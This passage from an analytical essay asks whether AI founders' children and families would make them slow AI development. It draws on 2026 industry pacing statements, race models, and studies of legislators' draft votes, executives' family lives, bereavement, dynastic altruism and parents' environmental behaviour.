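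But employees don't always want more speed. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A leader who wanted to slow down might now find more support inside the company than in 2023.

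### Leaders who ask for a slowdown and keep building

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. In its model, when the danger is high enough, each company wants to stop only if its rival also stops. If companies learn of a rival's stop too slowly, each can keep racing because the other does, until disaster. If each also thinks the other is probably the kind of company that never stops, racing is the only outcome. A leader's public reputation could therefore affect what rivals do. Musk's statement that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to gives rivals little reason to stop first.

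The requests became more urgent during the year. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, Altman said that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. OpenAI's own statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was less urgent. It said AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

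After Amodei's September essay, the other leaders backed him but differed on what should follow. Sharma reports that Altman agreed to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models before release, and Hassabis wanted an industry standards body. None of these measures would directly limit how fast a company could develop AI. Apart from some temporary pauses at OpenAI, the companies kept building.

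Governments were less interested. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that a Chinese state newspaper called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. On 29 September, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's terms as internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee.

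The accord sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if such measures made every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety instead of a twentieth, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing faster.

One interpretation is that competition keeps the leaders from slowing down alone, even if they want to. In the first table above, someone who sincerely wanted both companies to go slowly would ask for an agreement and go fast until there was one. The leaders also face pressure from outside their companies. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI, so a slowdown could cost money even for people who have never worked in the industry.

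The plea can also be read as self-serving. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A slowdown could preserve the lead of the companies already in front, and expensive tests would be hardest on small rivals. A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing a possible sale of shares to the public, while xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

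We can't tell which reading is right from leaders' public statements. In the table, A's leader gains at least 45 points if B slows down, whatever A does. So every leader has a reason to call for restraint, even one who doesn't plan to slow down.

Support for binding rules is better evidence, because the rules would also restrain the company asking for them. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training, including Anthropic's. This makes his plea harder to dismiss as marketing, though he could still expect Anthropic to cope with the rules better than its rivals.

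Even if competition now constrains the leaders of AI companies, some of them helped to create it. Amodei's strategy is to compete at the front and show rivals that careful work can be profitable, which he calls a "race to the top". thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. In Gan's model, adding a third company to a race between two raises the risk from 53 to 75 per cent. A founder's private motives may therefore matter most when the founder is deciding whether to start a company, before there are investors to satisfy or a lead to protect. Amodei chose to start one in 2021 and Musk did so in 2023, when each already believed that AI could be extremely dangerous.

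## Evidence from legislators and executives on children, marriage and bereavement

There are too few AI founders for a natural experiment, but thousands of people have served in the US Congress, and their votes are public. Between 1917 and 1974, many of those votes helped determine how many young men the army could conscript, and some of the legislators had draft-age sons.

### Sons of draft age

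McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin in the Game*, collected votes on conscription from the two world wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War. They used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft, and found most of the legislators' children in census records. Their main comparison covers 103 votes and 1,427 legislators who had at least one child of draft age. They included children up to four years too young, because a war could easily last until a boy of 15 was old enough to fight.

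Legislators with a son in this age range voted for conscription 56 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those with only daughters in it. The gap was 7 to 11 percentage points after adjusting for family size and other differences. By comparison, belonging to the president's party made a difference of about 11 points.

All of these legislators were parents, so differences in who chooses to have children could not distort the result. Chance determined which of them had sons and, as expected, those with sons and those without did not differ significantly in party, age, income or length of service.

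To test whether having a son changed a father's politics in some general way unrelated to the draft, McGuirk and colleagues looked at what happened when a child became too old for conscription. Among legislators with only one son, support for the draft jumped by almost 19 points at the upper age limit. There was no such jump among legislators with only one daughter.

The upper age limit also varied from vote to vote, between 25 and 45, so the same legislator could have a son at risk in one vote and not in the next. Comparing each legislator only with themselves removes lasting differences between people, such as ideology, and the effect is still 6 to 11 points. On votes unrelated to the draft, having a draft-age son made no difference.

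These figures may be too low, because legislators with daughters could have worried about a son-in-law being drafted. Legislators with daughters but no sons supported conscription in 61 per cent of votes when a daughter was of draft age, and in 67 per cent otherwise.

Legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription a year after their youngest son passed the age limit than a year before. J. D. Vance's argument that parents learn which policies do harm does not explain this change. A father who studied the draft more closely because his son might have to fight, and came to oppose it for everyone's sake, would have gone on opposing it once his son was safe. McGuirk told Tufts Now, his university's news site, that "if you change their private incentives, they will change how they vote".

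So fear for a child can change what a powerful person decides without making them care more about other people's children. If founders respond the same way, a founder who became convinced his own family was safe might lose interest in safety quite quickly.

The danger to each son was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in battle, although he could also come home injured or traumatised. One vote rarely decides a bill, so a legislator could hardly expect to save his son by voting no. Perhaps the fathers who voted no simply could not bring themselves to vote for sending their sons to war, whatever the odds. Most legislators with draft-age sons still voted for conscription.

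Small changes in many legislators' votes can still alter policy. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had had a child at risk, supporters of conscription would have lost 30 of the 88 votes they won. One of these was the Senate's 1970 rejection of a proposal that would in effect have ended the draft.

The fathers were not necessarily right. In August 1941, less than four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to extend conscripts' army service. One more vote from a father worried about his son could have defeated the bill. A personal stake makes a leader protect his family, which may or may not be good for the country.

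### The rise and fall of the daughters effect

A well-known earlier study, *Female Socialization* (Washington 2008), compared members of Congress who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. Each daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights. Washington attributed this to fathers becoming more sympathetic to women's interests when they raise daughters.

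*The Daughters Vote*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that House members with one son and one daughter scored nine points higher than those with two sons on a women's organisation's 100-point scale. It also reports that Washington found a similar effect in both parties and in every Congress she examined between 1997 and 2004.

Later researchers had trouble replicating the effect. Costa, Greenlee and colleagues (2019), in *Family Ties?*, studied the five congresses that sat from 2007 to 2016 and found no effect once they accounted for party. They suggested that party leaders had gained so much control over members that members could no longer act on private sympathies. This explanation was plausible, and it would have meant that the effect was real but appeared only when members had some freedom to act on their own views.

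Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, tested that idea by going back to 1981, when the parties were less polarised. If party pressure had suppressed the effect, the effect should have been strong in the 1980s, but it was close to zero then too. The table shows their estimates on a scale from 0 to 1, on which Democrats and Republicans were about 0.65 apart in the years Washington studied.

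| Congresses | Years | Effect of each daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Those Washington studied | 1997–2004 | 0.056 |
| Those Costa and colleagues studied | 2007–2016 | 0.026 |
| All 20 congresses | 1981–2020 | 0.019 |

The last estimate could be zero, since its margin of error runs from −0.010 to 0.049. Green and colleagues then separated the members who had served during the four congresses Washington studied from the rest. Those members showed the effect throughout their careers, including the years before and after her study, while the others showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. Something was unusual about the members she studied, rather than about the period or the bills they voted on.

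The most likely explanation is luck. A child's sex is random, so liberal and conservative parents should have the same share of daughters on average over many groups, but in a single group of about 400 parents, the liberals may happen to have had more. Members of Congress often keep their seats for years, so the same accident can appear in one Congress after another. The four congresses that showed the effect had many members in common, so they were not four independent confirmations.

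Green and colleagues calculate that, if daughters had no effect, a result as strong as Washington's would occur by chance in slightly fewer than 1 in 100 studies. But researchers can look for effects of daughters in many countries, periods and professions, and journals prefer striking results. If researchers ran 100 such studies and daughters had no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about 60 per cent.

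Green and colleagues recoded the families and the votes, tried different methods, and got the same result as Washington for the years she studied, so she had not manipulated her data. But even a careful researcher using a real natural experiment can be misled, and the only reliable way to find out is to repeat the study on different people.

A plausible explanation of why daughters change their parents' politics adds little to the evidence, because researchers can easily explain a shift in either direction. Conley and Rauscher, in *The Effect of Daughters on Partisanship*, found that daughters made ordinary Americans identify with the more conservative party. Green and colleagues point out that researchers have attributed liberal shifts to fathers' wish to protect their daughters from discrimination, and conservative shifts to fathers' disapproval of teenage sex.

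The conscription study also relies on the sex of legislators' children, so it could have some of the same problems. In one of its four main versions, the result is only borderline. Chance, which probably misled Washington, could have given more sons to legislators who already disliked the draft, but it would not have made the same legislators change their votes when a son reached the age limit. Green and colleagues repeated the daughters study on later congresses, but nobody can do that with the conscription study because the United States ended the draft in 1973.

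### Daughters and company policy

Executives resemble AI founders more than legislators do, because they direct companies and can often act without winning a vote. But researchers still dispute how much chief executives affect their companies, and if most have little effect, whether they have children can't matter much to what their companies do.

Cronqvist and Yu, in *Shaped by Their Daughters*, looked for a daughters effect in large American companies between 1992 and 2012. They compared data on 416 chief executives and their 1,084 children with ratings of each company's social responsibility. Companies whose chief executive had a daughter were rated about 9.1 per cent higher, relative to the median company. The difference came mainly from ratings for diversity, the environment and the treatment of employees.

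They checked whether parents might have influenced the sex of their children, for example by looking only at first-born children and at the years before the Supreme Court's abortion ruling in *Roe v. Wade*. These checks are sensible but do not address the problem that Green and colleagues found. The more socially minded executives could have had more daughters by chance, even if no parents influenced the sex of their children. The sample of 416 chief executives is about as large as the group of parents in a single Congress.

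The estimated cost is another reason for doubt. Cronqvist and Yu calculate that the median company led by the parent of a daughter spends an extra 10.4 per cent of its net income on social responsibility each year, which would be $104 million for a company that earns $1 billion. It would be surprising if the sex of one person's child regularly cost companies this much without shareholders objecting.

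The theory is that fathers of daughters adopt some values that are more common among women. Even if this effect is real, it is not quite the one that matters for AI, which is whether having children makes people think further ahead. Fathers of sons have just as much reason as fathers of daughters to worry about the state of the world in 2080.

A Chinese study is more relevant because it is about risk. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Do CEOs Who Are Raising Daughters Reduce Company Risk-taking?*, examined companies not owned by the state between 2000 and 2019. Companies whose chief executives had daughters took fewer risks and were better at avoiding financial crises than those whose chief executives had only sons. The difference was greater among female chief executives and among those born in strongly patriarchal regions.

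A child's sex is less reliably random in China than in most countries, because many parents there have used abortion to avoid having girls. Couples who accept a daughter may differ in other ways from those who insist on a son. Family size can also distort comparisons between people with a daughter and people with only sons. A parent of one child has about a one in two chance of having a daughter, while a parent of three has about a seven in eight chance of having at least one. Unless researchers fully account for family size, an apparent effect of daughters may partly be an effect of having more children.

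### More children and a safer job

The number of children seems to have a different effect from their sex. *Family to Firm Expansion* (Liao, Nguyen and Pawlina, 2022) studied 432 chief executives of America's largest listed companies between 1998 and 2018. The table shows the main results for each additional child.

| Company behaviour | Typical level | Change with each additional child |
|---|---|---|
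| Capital spending as a share of assets | 4.5% | Up 0.2 percentage points |
| Chance of very large capital spending in a year | 9.7% | Up 1.1 percentage points |
| Chance of an acquisition in a year | 34.3% | Up 1.7 percentage points |
| Volatility of earnings per share | 0.475 | Down 2.1% |

Chief executives with more children therefore expanded their companies faster but kept earnings steadier. Whether they seem bold or cautious depends on whether one looks at investment or earnings.

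Liao and colleagues attribute both results to job security. Losing the job does more harm to a parent, because a large family depends on the income and the children may suffer from the damage to the parent's reputation. Expansion makes the chief executive harder to replace, because a bigger company is more expensive to hand over to someone else. Steady earnings also protect the job, since directors are most likely to dismiss a chief executive after a very bad year.

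Shareholders did not seem to benefit. For each additional child a chief executive had, an extra dollar of capital spending added about 40 cents less to the company's market value. Share prices also reacted worse to acquisitions by chief executives with more children. Liao and colleagues think parents may have less time to examine each project, as well as a private reason to expand.

Nobody measured whether these executives feared losing their jobs. The study's mathematical model assumes that each additional child multiplies the personal loss from dismissal by about 2.7. The effect on investment was also strongest where oversight was weak, for example where the chief executive also chaired the board, and those executives presumably had less reason to fear dismissal. Liao and colleagues argue that they had more freedom to act on the fear. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear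 if confident people tended to have large families, run large companies and dislike supervision.

Liao and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations. They included a measure of overconfidence and found that investment rose when a company appointed a chief executive with more children than the previous one. But a board that wants to expand may choose a different sort of person, who happens to have more children. The researchers also found family details for only about a third of the chief executives they looked up, and people who publicise their families may not be typical.

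If the explanation is right, it applies much better to Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei than to Musk and Zuckerberg, whom nobody else can fire. A parent who could be fired might avoid a long pause in development because investors would dislike it, even if the pause would make their child safer.

### What Danish chief executives did after a birth

People with different numbers of children may also differ in other ways, which complicates comparisons between them. *Fatherhood and Managerial Style* (Dahl, Dezsö and Ross, 2012) partly avoids this problem by following the same chief executives over time. It uses detailed Danish government records of families and pay to study 10,655 private companies with at least ten employees between 1996 and 2006. During those years, 1,383 male chief executives had 1,592 children.

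The study compared what each employee earned under the same chief executive before and after the birth. Employees earned 0.2 per cent, or about $100 a year, less than they otherwise would have. The chief executive's pay rose by 4.9 per cent.

For a chief executive on the average salary of about $126,000, that increase is worth roughly $6,200. In an average-sized company with 86 employees, a loss of $100 each adds up to $8,600. Although these sums are similar, Dahl and colleagues warn against assuming that the fathers were moving money from their staff to their families. New fathers may work harder, which would justify higher pay, and some births were followed by higher pay for everyone.

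Those exceptions were mostly daughters. When the chief executive's first child was a girl, women's pay rose by 1.1 per cent and men's by 0.6 per cent. When it was a boy, women's pay rose by 0.8 per cent and men's fell by 0.5 per cent. Dahl and colleagues suggest that a first daughter makes a man more generous, and that seeing his wife become a mother makes him think more highly of women in general.

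The daughters effect did not hold up in Congress, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the findings of Dahl and colleagues. They divided births by the sex of the child, the sex of the employee and whether the chief executive already had children. That gives eight estimates, and the more ways researchers divide a sample, the more likely they are to find a chance pattern. However, the sex of each child was at least close to random, because sex-selective abortion is very rare in Denmark.

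The overall fall in pay does not depend on the sex of the child, but the researchers acknowledge that this evidence has a different weakness, because couples choose when to have children. A man may start a family because he expects a pay rise, or because his company is entering a quiet period when he will have more time at home and his staff will get smaller increases.

Still, the study gives reason to doubt that becoming a father makes a leader care more about everyone. Providing for a child is also a reason to take more from other people. That reason is weaker for the very rich, who don't need more money to bring up a child, but a billionaire who wanted to pass on power or a place in history could still put his family first.

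### Marriage and risk

Marriage usually brings new responsibilities too, and married executives seem to take fewer risks. The finance professor Nikolai Roussanov told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that he and Pavel Savor had studied the 1,500 largest public companies in the United States. Companies with single chief executives invested almost 75 per cent more, relative to their assets, than those with married ones.

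Most of that gap arose because single chief executives tended to lead smaller and younger companies, which grow faster whoever is in charge. After Roussanov and Savor allowed for such differences, the gap shrank to about 10 per cent. The share prices of companies with single chief executives also fluctuated more.

People who like risk may be less likely to marry, so the researchers looked for something that affects marriage without affecting character, and chose divorce law. In American states with community property rules, divorce is much more expensive for a rich person, which is a reason not to marry. Chief executives in those states were more likely to be single, and their companies invested more and took greater risks.

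A company's location can also affect investment in ways unrelated to marital property law. California, for example, has community property and many fast-growing technology companies. The test works only if it separates the effect of the law from other differences between community property states and the rest.

Roussanov offered several reasons why marriage might lead chief executives to take fewer risks. One is that married people have a family to provide for, but he doubted that this worries people as rich as chief executives. He gave more attention to the idea that single people compete for partners, and that success and wealth help them do so. If that is right, married chief executives take fewer risks because they are no longer competing for a partner, not because they care more about the future.

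The results on marriage and on children are also opposite. Taken at face value, Roussanov's figure implies that married chief executives invest about 9 per cent less than single ones. Liao and colleagues' figure implies that having two children raises capital spending by about 9 per cent. The two figures can't be added together because the studies used different samples and measures, but having a family evidently does not make executives cautious in every sense.

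### Death, illness and the end of a career

Bereavement is a better test than marriage because people do not choose when a relative dies. *Life is Too Short?* (Liu, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2023) compares managers' decisions before and after a death in the family. Companies with bereaved chief executives spent less on capital projects and made fewer acquisitions. Bereaved fund managers also became more cautious, shifting their investments towards larger companies and keeping their portfolios closer to the market as a whole.

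These results are compatible with the theory that fear of death makes leaders hurry, because buying a rival or building a factory does not bring a cure for anyone's illness closer. An AI founder may think that his work will, so he could respond to a death by working faster even if most executives slow down. The results therefore show that bereavement can affect a company, but they are little help in predicting whether it would make an AI company speed up or slow down.

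The death of a colleague seems to have similar effects. McKnight's Senior Living reports on a Rice University study of 296 deaths of independent directors at large American companies between 2002 and 2012. Chief executives who had served on a board with one of these directors made fewer acquisitions after the death, especially if it was sudden.

A director's death may also make some chief executives more generous. Chen, Crossland and Huang (2019), in *That Could Have Been Me*, found that companies did more for social causes after one of their directors died. They think the death reminded chief executives of their own mortality, which can make people want to contribute to society. According to a summary by the business school INSEAD, the effect was stronger when the director had joined the board during the chief executive's tenure and when the death was sudden. Both would make it easier for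 a healthy chief executive to imagine having died instead.

According to the summary, a chief executive may at first withdraw from work and lose interest in expanding the company, and later wish to do something for others. This would explain how the same event could lead to both fewer acquisitions and more generosity. But Chen and colleagues found signs that the generosity went mainly to groups the chief executive already belonged to or identified with.

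It is also unclear how long these effects last. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How grief at work impacts CEOs (and their management forecasts)*, a researcher who studied how a colleague's death affected managers' financial forecasts said the effect disappeared after about a year. If the same is true of investment, a bereaved founder might delay one project without changing his long-term goals.

Losses in childhood may have more lasting effects. A study described by Cambridge Judge Business School found that fund managers whose parents had divorced, or who had lost a parent, before they were 20 took about 17 per cent less risk. The effect was greatest for those who were between 5 and 15 at the time. Dario Amodei lost his father as a graduate student, years before he ran a company, so neither this study nor the ones on bereaved chief executives fits his case well.

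Nearing the end of a career shortens a leader's time horizon without involving grief. Pascual Berrone writes in an article for the business school IESE that he and his colleagues studied 264 large American companies, a fifth of them family businesses, over 12 years. They used foreign acquisitions to measure willingness to take risks, because these cost a lot at first and can take years to pay off.

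Most chief executives became more cautious as they approached retirement. Chief executives of family businesses became more willing to buy foreign companies, but only if the family both owned and managed the business. Those who expected a relative to succeed them were the least cautious. Berrone quotes Bob de Kuyper, who expanded his family's Dutch distillery into China when he was near retirement. He expected to wait 20 years for results, which he called "a short-term timeline for a 315-year-old company".

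This is the clearest case in which a family tie seems to make an executive think further ahead, and it led to more risk. The evidence comes from a small group, because a fifth of 264 companies is about 53, and fewer still would have had a chief executive near retirement with a relative ready to take over. Boards may also keep a risk-taking chief executive longer if he belongs to the family that owns the company.

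The family businesses were looking after their own future. A founder who hoped to leave an AI company to his children might invest for the next 50 years and guard its reputation carefully, but he would not necessarily care about harm the company could do to others. He might even be more determined to beat competitors, since his children would inherit the gains.

### Whose children are at risk, and who else benefits

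The table sorts the main findings by what the leader had at stake and by who gained from the change in behaviour.

| Finding | What was at stake | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers of draft-age sons opposed conscription (McGuirk and colleagues) | One son's life, within a few years | The son, and other people's sons |
| Danish fathers raised their own pay (Dahl and colleagues) | The cost of bringing up a child now | The father's household |
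| Parents of more children expanded their companies (Liao and colleagues) | The parent's job, within a few years | The parent |
| Family executives bought companies near retirement (IESE) | A family business, over decades | The family, if the purchases paid off |
| Parents of daughters ran more responsible companies (Cronqvist and Yu) | Nothing specific to the daughter | Employees and the public |
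| Companies gave more after a director's death (Chen and colleagues) | The chief executive's own sense of purpose | Others, especially people close to the chief executive |

The evidence is strongest where a particular child faced a particular near-term danger. None of these studies concerns a harm that would fall on everyone many years later. Ratings of social responsibility come closest, because they include the environment, but they combine it with many other things. Studies of parents' environmental behaviour give more direct evidence on distant, shared harms.

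The difference may matter more than the size of the risk. Legislators responded to a danger that killed about 1 in 500 of the men who registered for the draft. Musk puts the chance of annihilation by AI at 20 per cent, a hundred times as high, and he is still building AI. That would be very hard to explain if parents responded mainly to the probability of losing a child.

A legislator voting on conscription knew which son could have to fight, roughly when, and which way to vote if he objected. Anderson's imaginary button, which Altman refused to press, has the same features. The danger from training a stronger model is harder for the person approving it to picture, because it depends on many later decisions, some of them by other companies, and no single step seems to put a particular child at risk.

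Competition makes this worse, because a founder can tell himself that his children would face much the same danger if he stopped. A legislator could say something similar about his one vote, yet some voted against the draft. Voting no could hurt a legislator's chances of re-election, since those with draft-age sons were less likely to win during the First World War, when conscription was popular. But the vote itself took a few seconds, while a founder who paused his AI company could lose billions of dollars and many years of work.

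Other people seem to benefit when a leader cannot protect his family separately. A legislator could try to get his son into the National Guard, but any vote to exempt his son also exempted other people's sons. The Danish fathers could help their families without helping anyone else, and on average their employees were paid slightly less.

As with conscription, a founder cannot exempt only his own children from a risk of extinction, but that risk does not single out particular children the way conscription does. Screen time, which worries Altman, can harm a particular child, but a parent can limit it at home.

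## Whether care for one's own children extends to the distant future

Legislators protected sons the army might have drafted within a few years. Human extinction would also prevent the lives of people hundreds or thousands of years from now, whom nobody running an AI company will meet. Economists have worked out how love for one child could still give a parent a stake in those distant lives.

### Ten generations of descendants

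The economist Robert Barro used the idea of dynastic altruism in a 1974 paper about government debt. Suppose a government borrows enough to give every household $1,000 and plans to tax the next generation to repay the debt. Parents who care about their children could save the money for them to pay the tax with, so nobody would end up richer or poorer. If the government taxed the great-grandchildren instead, each generation could pass the money on until the tax was due.

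In 1988 Barro and Gary Becker built a theory of family size on the same idea. A parent's total welfare, U0, is what the parent gets from their own life, u0, plus the child's total welfare multiplied by a weight, β:

U0 = u0 + β × U1

The child cares about the grandchild in the same way, so U1 = u1 + β × U2, and so on. Putting each equation into the one before it gives

U0 = u0 + β × u1 + β² × u2 + β³ × u3 + …

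Heckman (2020) explains in lecture slides that how much parents care about each child sets the discount rate between generations. If each generation gives the next a weight of β, generation n gets a weight of βⁿ.

If β is 0.7, a parent gives a child's life 70 per cent as much weight as their own, a grandchild's 49 per cent and a tenth-generation descendant's about 3 per cent. With 30 years to a generation, this equals a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. If β is 0.5, the tenth generation gets only 0.1 per cent, which equals a discount rate of 2.3 per cent a year. A modest difference in how much parents care about their children therefore becomes a nearly thirtyfold difference in the weight they give to descendants 300 years later.

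A parent with a β of 0.7 is still far more patient than someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, for whom a life 300 years away counts for less than a two-millionth of a life today. But the weight shrinks with each generation, so all later generations combined count for only 2.3 times as much as the parent's own life. Children and grandchildren make up just over half of that, so even a parent who fits the theory perfectly cares mostly about people they will probably meet.

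The theory also requires every generation to have children and to care about them as much as the previous generation cared about its own. If a founder's only child has no children, the founder's stake ends with that child. The stake also shrinks if parents want their children to be happy but don't share their children's hopes for later generations.

The number of children matters too. If a parent of two gave each child a weight of 0.7, the next generation would count for 1.4 times as much as the parent. If every later generation did the same, each would count for more than the one before, and the tenth would count for about 29 times as much as the original parent. Becker and Barro assumed that parents care less about each child as the number of children rises, which counteracts this growth.

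### An advantage for one's own family

Someone who cares about their family line may not care about humanity. Suppose a founder can pay for research that lowers everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or for private protection that lowers the risk by 1 point for the founder's two children and nobody else. The research would save about eight million lives on average. But the private protection would reduce the children's risk by ten times as much, so a founder who cared only about the family would choose it.

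A parent can also help a child by putting them ahead of other people's children. Money, a place at a famous university or control of a powerful company is worth more to the child if few others have it. For a founder who thinks this way, a larger stake in the family's future is a reason to compete harder.

Over a long enough period, this conflict weakens because families mix. If everyone has two children, a founder will have up to 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. Each of them will also descend from as many as 1,023 other people of the founder's generation, so a founder who cared about them would have a reason to protect other families too. But a founder with a β of 0.7 gives that whole generation a weight of only 3 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for their own children.

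### Concern that needs no relatives

The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a much wider concern in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors could rebuild a civilisation that might last for millions of years.

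Parfit also pointed out that large policy choices change who will exist, because they affect who meets whom and when couples have children. After a few generations, the population consists of different people than it would have under another policy. Someone born under the worse policy can't complain that it harmed them, since they would never have lived under the better one. This is a problem for a person-affecting view and for anyone who hopes that love for particular people can extend to the distant future. A founder's choices may determine which descendants they have in 300 years, so the founder can care about them only as whoever happens to be born.

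On the impersonal view, so many people could live in the future that they outweigh every other consideration. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the group of galaxies around our own has ten trillion stars, and supposes that each could support ten billion people. On these figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling those galaxies. This sounds like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

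Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny part of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The next table compares his figure with what a parent would accept under dynastic altruism. It assumes that success is otherwise almost certain and would benefit every later generation equally, and it leaves out anyone who might die while waiting. At a discount rate of 1.2 per cent a year, for example, a ten-month delay reduces the benefit's value to the parent by about 1 per cent.

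| How much each generation counts | Weight of the tenth generation | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as the one before | 0.1% | 5 months |
| 70% as much as the one before | 3% | 10 months |
| 90% as much as the one before | 35% | Nearly 3 years |
| As much as every other (Bostrom) | 100% | More than 10 million years |

Even unusually devoted parents, who give each generation 90 per cent of the weight they give the one before, would wait less than three years. If founders acted on the impersonal view, they would care far more about safety than they would out of any realistic love for their descendants. They would not need children to care this much, which is close to Amanda Askell's answer to Musk.

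Bostrom gives different advice to people who hold a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling the galaxies, extinction is a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty or disease. If some people might live that long, speed matters as well as safety. He developed this idea in his 2026 paper on timing.

### Strong feelings and large numbers

Impartial concern may be too weak to change what people do. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagined how a humane European would react if an earthquake swallowed China. The man would express his sorrow and then go about his business, but he would lose a night's sleep if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. He would probably care even less about people who might one day live in distant galaxies.

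Some modern evidence supports Smith's view. *For the Future of Our Grandchildren* (Voorintholt, van den Berg and Soetevent, 2025) describes an experiment by other researchers, who asked some people to think about how the environment would affect their children and others to think about the planet. Those who thought about their children reported greener intentions.

Smith thought that people would act less selfishly than they feel. He believed the same man would be horrified at the idea of letting all those strangers die to save his finger, because his conscience would make him see that he was only one person among many. A survey of parents, *The role of parental identity in experiencing climate change anxiety*, gives some support to this view. How important being a parent was to people explained about 0.5 per cent of the variation in their green behaviour, while how strongly they identified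 with the environment explained about 13 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, since people who behave in green ways are likely to describe themselves as environmentalists, but it shows that people can act on a concern that does not come from their children.

Another objection is that impartial concern can justify almost anything. If the galaxies have room for 10²³ people, raising the chance of reaching that future by one in a billion is worth 100 trillion lives, more than ten thousand times today's population. A founder who thinks the company has improved humanity's chances by that much could excuse great harm to living people, and nobody could check the estimate. Bostrom argues for prioritizing safety, but founders who believe they are more careful than their rivals could take his argument as a reason to build AI before those rivals do.

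Love for a child is strong and hard to replace with a calculation, but it can be short-sighted. Legislators, for example, became more willing to support the draft once their own sons were too old for it. Such love also does little to restrain a parent who, like Altman, does not see building AI as a gamble with the child's life.

### Whether new parents become greener

Researchers can use climate change to test whether parents act on distant, shared dangers. Its worst effects will fall on people who are now children or not yet born, and several long-running surveys have asked the same people about the environment before and after they had a baby.

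*The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* (Thomas, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) followed 18,176 British adults between surveys about three years apart. In that time 1,656 of them had a child, including 740 who became parents for the first time. The study compared changes in three attitudes and 11 habits, and adjusted for the differences that so many tests would produce by chance.

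After having a child, people were slightly less likely to take public transport, share car journeys, or put on warmer clothes instead of turning on the heating. The changes were no more than 0.15 points on a five-point scale. First-time parents who already cared about the environment wanted to do more for it, but their habits did not improve.

Thomas and colleagues think that a baby's immediate needs outweigh concern for its distant future. They cite interviews in which new mothers chose greener cleaning products to keep chemicals away from the baby, but also used more energy to keep it warm. Both choices protected their own children, but only the first also helped other people's. Shrum and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review of the green parenthood effect*, similarly conclude that parents of young children are unlikely to adopt green habits that don't directly benefit their own children's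 health.

Parents also seem to cause more pollution than other adults. In *Do parents counter-balance the carbon emissions of their children?*, Nordström, Shogren and Thunström (2020) estimated the emissions of 2,692 Swedish households from their spending. Not counting the children's own emissions, couples with children emitted about 718 kg more carbon dioxide a year than couples without. Most of the difference came from driving and food.

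Nordström and colleagues describe this as a 26 per cent increase, but they compared it with their equation's prediction for an imaginary couple aged zero with no income. The average childless couple in their sample emitted 6,738 kg, so the difference is closer to 11 per cent. It may be smaller still, because childless couples spent more on package holidays abroad, and the study counted only 130 kg for any household that flew, about the amount for a return flight between Stockholm and Gothenburg. The study also compares different people at one time, so it can't show that having children caused the difference.

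Parents may care about the future but lack the time to act on it. Nordström and colleagues report that Swedish parents of young children have about four hours of leisure a day, compared with about five for young women without children and six for young men without children. If lack of time is the obstacle, parents' concern should show up in their attitudes, or return as their children grow.

Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, used up to seven yearly surveys of 23,027 New Zealanders, who had 1,522 babies during the study. People did not become more willing to make sacrifices for the environment while expecting a baby or after the birth. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick the method that gave the most interesting result. An extra analysis suggested that first-time parents became more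 convinced that climate change was real.

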